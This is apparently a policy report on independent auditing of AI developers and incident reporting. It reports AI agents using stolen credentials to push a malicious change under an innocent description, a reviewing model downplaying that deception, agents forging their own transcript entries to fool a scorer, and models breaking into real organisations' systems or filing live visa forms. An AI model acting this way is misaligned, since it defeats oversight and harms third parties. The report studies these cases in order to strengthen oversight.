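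The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second Sol agent check, it replied that the first may have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no outright lie but could not rule one out.

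The assessor read the evidence through a model that OpenAI, the company being assessed, had built and that shared the tendencies of the models under investigation. This partly undoes the separation of duties. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential records to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that, but it would have been less capable.

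The inquiry still produced far more than OpenAI's account alone would have. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 91 pages, against OpenAI's 37, and METR was the one to describe how the agents had organised themselves. One reader commenting on an online copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice. OpenAI gave generous access but could have withdrawn it at any time.

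### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Two weeks after the report came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these "embedded" evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff directly. They could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

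The main benefit of embedding evaluators would be that they could ask questions as events happen. The visitors of July 2026 arrived after the breach and read records. An evaluator present in June could have asked the on-call staff during the run why it was still going. But Anthropic says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and the term "employee-like" doesn't specify much, since employees differ widely in what they can see. Anthropic also plans to keep training and releasing models while the details develop, so releases don't yet require an evaluator's agreement.

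On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, so a damaging finding by its evaluators could reduce its consulting sales.

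More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions for an evaluator: AI developers should not own or govern it, it should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds. There is no sign that Accenture fails the first or third condition, but it fails the second on any ordinary reading of "significant". It would also fail the second as an evaluator of OpenAI, with which it had announced a similar partnership days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

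Anthropic says it is starting this way because the work is urgent and no better system of payment exists. It also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. It agrees that the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Until then, it wants to try several evaluators under different arrangements, and it is discussing a pilot with METR in which METR would use its own funds. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the contract is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name more evaluators within weeks.

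This is a good argument for starting before the rules are complete, since people who have tried embedded evaluation will write better rules for it, but a weaker one for starting with a business partner. Anthropic could reply that few firms of Accenture's size have no dealings with AI developers, and that other evaluators have critics too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. If no evaluator is free of ties, a developer needs several with different ties, so they are less likely to overlook the same things.

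### Laws, bills and the White House Accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A duty to be audited does not by itself prevent a developer from choosing its auditor. When the law requires a company to have its accounts audited, the company usually selects the auditor, pays the fee and can hire another firm later. If AI audits work the same way, a developer could replace an auditor after a harsh report, and every firm that wanted the work would know this.

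California lawmakers have proposed two bills on oversight of AI auditors, described here in their 2025 versions. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Clients would still choose, pay and dismiss their auditors, but a careless auditor would risk its standing with the state. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw that designation. Certified developers would have a better defence in some lawsuits over harm. A developer could choose among the approved bodies, or use none, and would presumably pay the one it chose. Certifiers might therefore compete for customers by being lenient, so much depends on how closely the attorney general supervises them.

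In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, committed to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Associated Press reports that the Accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that disagreed with its auditor could replace the auditor or stop using one without breaking any law.

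The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, says that developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to let external evaluators test them free of charge, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Without free access, METR, a small evaluator, would have had to pay $400,000 for six days' work.

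### What happened in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when the audited party stops choosing and paying the auditor, though it comes from factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years, and put a randomly chosen half of the plants under different rules:

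- The plant received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- The auditor's fee was fixed and came from a central pool.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

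The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If plants' emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a typical plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but the researchers had changed only how the auditor got the job and who checked the auditor's work.

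The plants that came under the new rules were chosen at random, so the rules very likely caused the difference. But the researchers introduced the rules as a package, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the random assignment, the pay or the back-checks. The effect on pollution also depended on the regulator being able to punish a plant after receiving an honest report.

| Feature | Gujarat, new rules | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
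|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Chance | OpenAI, by invitation | Anthropic |
| Who paid | A central pool, at a fixed fee | METR, with free model use from OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Second check on the assessor | Random repeat measurements | None in the terms | Not settled |
| Standard to judge against | A legal limit | Seven questions, with no pass mark | Not settled |
| Who could enforce it | The state regulator | Nobody, under the terms | Nobody, under the terms announced |

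The central pool would be the easiest feature for AI audits to borrow. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. It puts the cost at about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, four times the top of that range, so the obstacle to a pool is getting developers to give up the choice of assessor, not a lack of money.

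Back-checks might even be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a stored model stays the same, so a second team could rerun a random sample of tests on the same version. If the team rechecked one finding in five, an auditor who had falsified ten would face a chance of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

that it would recheck at least one of them. The developer would have to keep the model available, which OpenAI did not do with the research model.

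Random assignment is harder in AI, which has a handful of leading developers and few organisations able to assess them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a working market of auditors. If a draw had to exclude any firm that does business with the developer, only one or two might be left.

The lack of an agreed standard may matter most. Anyone can compare a soot reading with a legal limit. An AI auditor can say whether a company followed its own safety framework, but there is no agreed measure for terms such as "sufficiently minimize", OpenAI's test for how much risk may remain. An auditor who wants to please the company can interpret those words leniently without falsifying anything, and a back-check would not catch it.

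### The objections

Critics of compulsory audits can point out that most people who could judge a frontier model already work for the companies that build them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) agrees, but treats this as a reason to legislate. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill to have outside experts assess whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, and argues that guaranteed demand would create a profession, as it did for inspectors and financial auditors. That is plausible over a decade, but it is less certain that enough auditors will be ready by 2028, and a rushed start could leave the work to firms that can audit paperwork but not models. A company could start internal audits sooner because it can reassign its own experts.

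Secrecy is also a serious objection, since every evaluator with wide access is one more person who could leak or steal information. An embedded evaluator who could request access to model weights would count as one of the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 protections do not cover. METR's *Our approach to security* (2026) describes how the evaluator addresses this risk by sorting company data by sensitivity, keeping the most sensitive material behind internal barriers, isolating its networks and watching for signs of attack. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, but that type of audit examines how an organisation has designed its security at one moment, not how well the security works over a year.

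Having evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces the risk further, because the records never leave. Setting separate rules for what evaluators may see and what they may publish also helps. OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' raw reasoning but restricted how much of it they could quote, which protected its methods while hindering the inquiry little. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for leaving a question out altogether. An evaluator could have examined why staff let the run continue and still published nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

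METR's investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting evaluators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their main claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and their reasoning was sensible, since they depend on developers for access. But a report written by invitation is likely to be gentler than the evidence alone would make it.

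METR has called for developers to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the law required developers to admit investigators after a serious incident, as airlines must after a crash, investigators would have less need to stay on good terms with developers. Requiring access for ordinary pre-release tests would have the same effect. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

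The remaining objection, which applies even to a perfectly independent auditor, is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. The July agents came close to doing this when they worked out how to fake entries in their own transcripts to fool the scorer. METR found successful fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials. An auditor who relies on a model's own records may therefore first have to prove that they are genuine.

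Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests, because they can examine how a model behaves in ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations without anyone noticing at the time. An outsider with employee-like access could run the same kind of search without waiting for an accident at another company, provided that the records are stored where the model cannot access them.

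## Measured effects in software, medicine and finance

Factories in the Gujarat trial were randomly assigned to the new audit rules, so the researchers could attribute the improvement to the rules. Few studies of the four controls can do this, because most compare organisations that chose their own controls. An organisation that insists on strict approval may differ from others in many ways besides its controls.

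### Approval boards

The best-known figures on change control come from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software professionals about how they build and release software. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on DORA's early surveys. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the book reports that teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board, took longer to deliver changes, released less often and were slower to restore service after a failure. The book found no correlation between external approval and the share of changes that failed, and called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

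DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) tested the question again with almost 1,000 respondents. It sorted them into four performance groups by how often they released, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service and how often changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. Those who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest. The survey again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did support the explanation that approvals slow releases, so teams put more changes into each one, which makes it riskier.

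DORA accepts that no individual should control a change from end to end, and recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change during code review, alongside automated tests. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that board members far from a change may not understand what it will do, and that sending every change through the same process leaves less attention for the risky ones. The finding concerns who approves a change and when, so it does not support dropping review altogether.

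### Why the surveys cannot settle the cause

DORA notes that organisations often respond to faulty releases by adding approvals. If so, instability leads organisations to set up approval boards, and a survey at a single point in time would find boards at unstable organisations even if the boards were helping. DORA nevertheless concluded that adding approvals makes things worse.

A third factor could also explain both the approval boards and the poor performance. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in the survey, which DORA attributed partly to heavy process and partly to tightly coupled systems, in which a change to one component easily breaks another. A company with such a system has good reason to release slowly and to want a board. DORA checked for the influence of company size and industry, but it could not adjust for everything that makes a system fragile. Testing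 whether boards cause poor performance would require assigning them to teams at random, or at least following the same teams before and after a rule change.

The respondents may not be typical either. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached people who already knew DevOps, a movement that favours frequent, automated releases. They also reported their own performance, which people can misjudge badly. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) cites a METR study in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

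The 2019 survey could have missed an effect on failures because it recorded failure rates in wide bands, the lowest from 0% to 15%. A board that cut a team's failure rate from 14% to 7% would have left it in the same band. Failure rates this low are common. In the 2025 survey, which used finer bands, about 62% of respondents reported a rate of 16% or less.

The batch-size explanation also raises a problem of measurement. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault that disrupts the service, and a team puts *k* changes into each release. The chance that a release fails is

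1 − 0.98^*k*

If each change has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure, about 18% of releases with 10 changes will fail and about 45% of releases with 30, even though the code is equally good. Thirty separate releases would produce 0.6 failures on average, and one release of 30 changes would produce 0.45. A team with a monthly approval board could therefore report a far higher failure rate than a team without one and still have slightly fewer failed releases. Large batches do lengthen outages, because engineers have to search 30 changes for the fault instead of one.

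The choice of denominator matters just as much when comparing DORA's top and bottom groups. The top group deployed 208 times as often, and each of its changes was one-seventh as likely to fail, so it had about 30 times as many failures. But it recovered 2,604 times faster, so its total time in a failed state was only about one-ninetieth as long. These are rough figures, calculated from survey bands. Whether more frequent but shorter failures are acceptable depends on the harm. A shop can tolerate 30 short outages, but fast recovery does little to reduce an irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data.

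### AI-assisted work and stability

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) uses a larger survey, with nearly 5,000 respondents and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It measures AI adoption by combining how much people rely on AI at work, how much they trust its output, and how often they turn to it when they have a problem. DORA then estimates how two people would differ if they had the same traits, environment and processes but different levels of adoption.

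People with higher AI adoption report faster delivery, better code and less stable releases. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput. A year later, higher adoption was associated with more throughput, but still with more instability. DORA interprets the improvement in throughput as a sign that people and tools had adapted, but says its survey data are poorly suited to explaining why stability had not also improved.

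Oddly, the same people report better code and more failures. Google Cloud (2025) suggests that AI increases the number of changes, which causes instability where testing, version control and feedback are weak. If so, the code can be fine while the process around it is overloaded, much as reviewers were at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Teams may also take more risks when their organisation's internal platform lets them recover quickly from failure. The 2025 report suggests "a form of risk compensation" at such organisations, in a passage that DORA later corrected for a misprint.

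DORA found no sign that instability did less damage among heavy users of AI. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is a useful test of the argument that instability hardly matters if AI also helps to fix faults quickly, although it has the same limits as the rest of the survey.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) forecasts that most organisations will go through an early period of lower productivity and stability, partly because of the time developers spend checking generated code, which it calls a "verification tax". It says testing and change approval will have to scale with the volume of code, but does not measure which form of approval handles that volume best.

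### Code review

Studies of code review can use project records instead of relying on self-reports. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component after release and tested whether this number was related to how the component's changes had been reviewed, controlling for other known predictors of defects, such as component size.

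The researchers separated two aspects of code review. Coverage is the share of changes that anyone reviewed. Participation is how involved the reviewers were, judged from signs such as whether authors approved their own changes, whether anyone discussed a change, and whether approval came too fast for a careful reading. The models linked low coverage to as many as two additional defects per component and low participation to as many as five. A project could therefore review every change and still have poor quality if the reviewers did little.

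This result has not held up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-release Defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and ran the same analysis on Google Chrome. The apparent effect of review varied greatly with the other variables they included, and models that left review out fitted the data as well or better. Past defects, module size and who wrote the module were stronger predictors. They also found that changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, so some of the defects attributed to thin review may have come from the files themselves.

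The two papers show that the size of code review's benefit remains unknown, even though review is one of the most widely used checks in software. They do not show that review is useless. Faults that reviewers catch before release do not appear in counts of post-release defects, and developers may review most carefully where they expect trouble, which would make review look less effective than it is.

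### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside customers' Windows machines. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent them a small configuration file for detecting a new kind of attack. Machines that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks.

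The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published that August, found that the new file used 21 input values but the program that read it supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory beyond those 20 values. Several checks had missed the mismatch. Earlier tests and files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. An automated validator passed the new file because it was built on the assumption that all 21 values would be present. Because these checks shared an assumption, their failures are another example of correlated error.

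CrowdStrike staged its larger software releases, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent configuration files of this type to all customers at once, including those who had chosen an older version, because a file that describes a new attack is most useful on the day it is written. After the outage, the company began to release these files in stages, starting with a canary group, and gave customers more control over when they received them. It also corrected the validator, added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its inputs, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

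A canary release would almost certainly have limited this failure. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and they crashed so quickly that monitoring could have revealed the fault within minutes. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but rollback could not fix machines that were unable to start, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

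A single dramatic failure cannot show how many failures staging prevents in general, and no controlled estimate appears to exist. Large operators release often enough to produce one by releasing some low-risk changes in stages and others all at once. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to live systems, which gives an idea of how many failures staging could affect. The share it prevents must be smaller, because some faults appear only at full scale or are too rare for a canary group to reveal.

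### Second checks on medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, particularly if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. This is an almost pure example of four-eyes approval. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found 13 studies of the practice, of mixed quality. Of the three rated good, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

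Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) studied nine wards of a children's hospital for *Associations between Double-checking and Medication Administration Errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and noted how each dose was checked. A reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

The observers distinguished two kinds of complete check. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without help. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for example by saying, "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?" Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check and only 1%, or 36 doses, an independent one. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

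Where the policy required a double-check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to contain an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of an error to a rise of about a fifth. Two independent checkers should do far better. If the second nurse caught nine in ten of the errors the first missed, the odds ratio would be close to 0.1. The checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

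Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for these. Nurses who ask for a check may have a specific doubt, which prompts a colleague to look properly, or they may be more careful in the first place. Because the study was observational, it is unclear which explanation is right. The 36 independently checked doses are too few to show how well independent checks work, and nurses may also have behaved differently because someone was watching.

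### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist requires the team to confirm certain points aloud before moving to the next stage of an operation. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

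Those effects are very large for a paper checklist. The study had no comparison group, so anything else that improved in those hospitals over the same months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Staff also knew that researchers were recording their results.

Checklists had a much larger test in Ontario, where hospitals adopted them under provincial policy. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both differences. A proportional fall as large as the earlier study's would have cut the death rate to about 0.38%.

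The Ontario result rules out an effect of that size, but its confidence interval includes a fall of up to 20% in the odds of death. Ontario's hospitals were also already safer than several of the original eight, so they had less room to improve. Hospital billing and discharge records probably missed many minor complications, and three months may be too short for a team to change how it works.

In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape gave a simpler explanation, that many teams had probably not used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported their own compliance, and nearly all said it was close to complete. But a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon scrubs in the next room, and Ontario required no standard training that might have prevented this.

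A randomised study in Norway supports the view that the way a hospital introduces the checklist matters. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*) introduced it, with staff training, to surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. Because the order was random, a general improvement over time is a less likely explanation than in the 2009 study. However, the study covered only two hospitals, and staff knew when they were using the checklist.

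### Internal controls and fraud

Finance has relied on separation of duties since before software existed, but there is little direct evidence of how much fraud it prevents. Researchers cannot ask a bank to let some clerks both enter and release payments to measure how much more is stolen, so they mostly compare companies whose auditors have already judged their controls good or bad.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires auditors of larger US listed companies to give an opinion on the controls behind the companies' accounts. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) found that companies whose auditors reported a material weakness, meaning one serious enough to let a significant misstatement through, were more likely to have a fraud by senior managers come to light later. The link came mainly from company-wide weaknesses, such as a poor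 control environment, and much less from weaknesses in the handling of a particular account.

The researchers consider two explanations. Weak controls may give managers the opportunity to cheat, or managers who intend to cheat, or who care little about accurate accounts, may also neglect the controls. If the weak controls are a symptom of such management, forcing the company to repair them might not prevent the fraud, because senior managers can often override controls.

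The data on both fraud and control weaknesses also contain errors. Researchers can count only discovered frauds, and an auditor's bad report may lead investigators to look harder at a company, which would make the measured link between weak controls and fraud too large. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of control weaknesses, only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time. Many companies with apparently sound controls may therefore have had weak ones, which would make the measured link too small.

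### Which checks reduced harm

The table compares the controls by who decided where they applied, since this largely determines how far the result can be trusted.

| Control | Who decided where it applied | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| External approval of software changes | Each organisation | Slower delivery; no fall in failures found |
| Code review with active reviewers | Developers and reviewers | Fewer defects in one analysis, no stable effect in another |
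| Required double check of medicines, nearly always primed | Hospital policy | No significant fall in errors |
| Optional double check of medicines | The nurse | 29% lower odds of an error |
| Surgical checklist in Ontario | Hospitals, under provincial policy | No significant fall in deaths or complications |
| Surgical checklist in Norway | Chance decided the order, at two hospitals | Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% |

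Checks seem to help more when the second person has to do some work of their own. A nurse who hears the answer before checking it adds little, and a distant board that reads a summary adds about as little. By contrast, the Norwegian teams had to stop and speak to one another, and technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Research on code review weakly supports this pattern, since participation mattered more than coverage in the study that found an effect.

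The other likely difference is whether people were willing to do the checks. Only the optional checks were associated with fewer errors, and the checklist had better results where researchers and staff set out to make it work than where a province told hospitals to adopt it. Part of this must be selection, because people who volunteer for a check are often more careful anyway. But selection cannot explain the whole Norwegian result, because each specialty's start date was random. A rule can still be necessary because some people will never volunteer, but a rule alone may only lead people to sign without checking.

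Compliance figures are a poor guide to whether the second check works. In the children's hospital, 93.5% of the doses that needed a double check received one, but only 1% received an independent one. A log with two names beside each dose would look the same whether or not the checks were independent, as would an AI developer's log with two approvals beside each change. To find out if the checks work, someone has to watch a sample of them or test the checkers with planted errors.

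Almost all of this evidence is about accidents. Only the fraud study covers deliberate harm, and it cannot separate the effect of dividing duties from that of honest management. Requiring a second signature may well deter some thefts, but deterred thefts do not appear in any dataset. The case for two-party control against insiders therefore still rests mainly on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 argument that a single breach of trust is not enough to compromise a system that requires two parties to act.

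## Whether incident counts can show an effect at AI developers

Nobody can yet say whether separation of duties, second signatures, capability gates or staged release have lowered the incident rate at an AI developer. An incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by a measure of exposure, such as releases or hours of use. To show that a control lowered this rate, a developer would need a fixed definition of an incident, a complete record of incidents, and a measure of exposure, both with and without the control. No developer appears to have published all of these.

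### What counts as an incident

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Someone counting incidents could reasonably record this as 20 incidents, one, or none.

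*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the definition of an AI incident used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard. The visa applications were probably a hazard, and the Hugging Face breach was probably an incident. The definition does not settle whether the breach counts as one incident or about 700, one for each agent that took part.

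Incident totals in public databases depend heavily on how incidents are counted. The AI Incident Database, a voluntary collection of reported cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news coverage, reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026 and has averaged more than 300 a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Over a year, that average is roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's 2025 total. Both cover everything from unintended outputs to deliberate misuse, across all kinds of organisation, so a change inside one developer would hardly affect either total. Both also depend mostly on public information. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases usually lack an agent's reasoning and other sensitive records, which investigators need to work out why a control failed.

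### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

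- Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights without authorisation, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

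A thief could therefore copy a model's weights without creating a reportable incident under the first heading, if nobody was hurt. That makes the count nearly useless for judging two-party authorization, which is meant to prevent such copying. Amendments narrowed some categories to events that result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The Hugging Face breach did not qualify either. A state official told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. One could argue that it fits the fourth category, because the agents faked parts of their own logs during a test of hacking rather than deception. But that category also requires a greater risk of catastrophe, which leaves a lot to judgement. A low count is weak evidence that controls are working if it leaves out the best-documented AI incident of the year.

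From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated figures, so there is no official total yet. Because the figures will not name companies, readers will not be able to match a change in the total to a control that one company introduced. The public cannot obtain the individual reports through records requests, and according to CalMatters (2025), even the versions sent to legislators may be redacted.

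OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The same event can therefore appear in European records but not California's. A draft of the EU's code of practice asked developers to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes, but Ezell and colleagues found no explanation of how to do the analysis. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent external investigation. No EU incident totals appear to be public.

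New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has produced no figures. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, the bill lawmakers passed in 2025 was broader than California's law and required companies to report even hacking that only had the potential to cause serious harm. New York has since amended the bill.

SB 53 was meant partly to generate evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure. In November 2026, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic and OpenAI both support reporting cases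 in which models exceed their authority, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). A wider definition would make the incident count more useful, but the count would jump in the year of the change. The state could publish figures under both definitions for a few years so that the jump isn't mistaken for a real rise in incidents.

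Wider reporting duties would still miss some incidents. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies they harmed, although several jurisdictions already required reports. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting of incidents involving agents and open models. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn of an attack, so it could record fewer incidents while the harm moves elsewhere.

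### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a developer has 4 incidents in a year in which its agents work 1 million hours. It then adds a control, and has 6 incidents the next year, when its agents work 3 million hours. The count rises by half, but the rate per million hours falls from 4 to 2. If the developer made 20 releases each year, the rate per release rises by half.

The right denominator for an incident rate depends on the control: releases for a capability gate, changes for change control, and agent-hours for a sandbox. A company that chooses the denominator after seeing the results could pick the one that makes its record look best. The total number of incidents still matters to people outside the company.

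Anthropic's search of about 141,000 evaluation transcripts, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, is one of the few published counts with a denominator. It found four break-ins, or 2.8 per 100,000 transcripts. With only four events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.3 per 100,000, assuming the search missed no break-ins.

### Why a count can mislead

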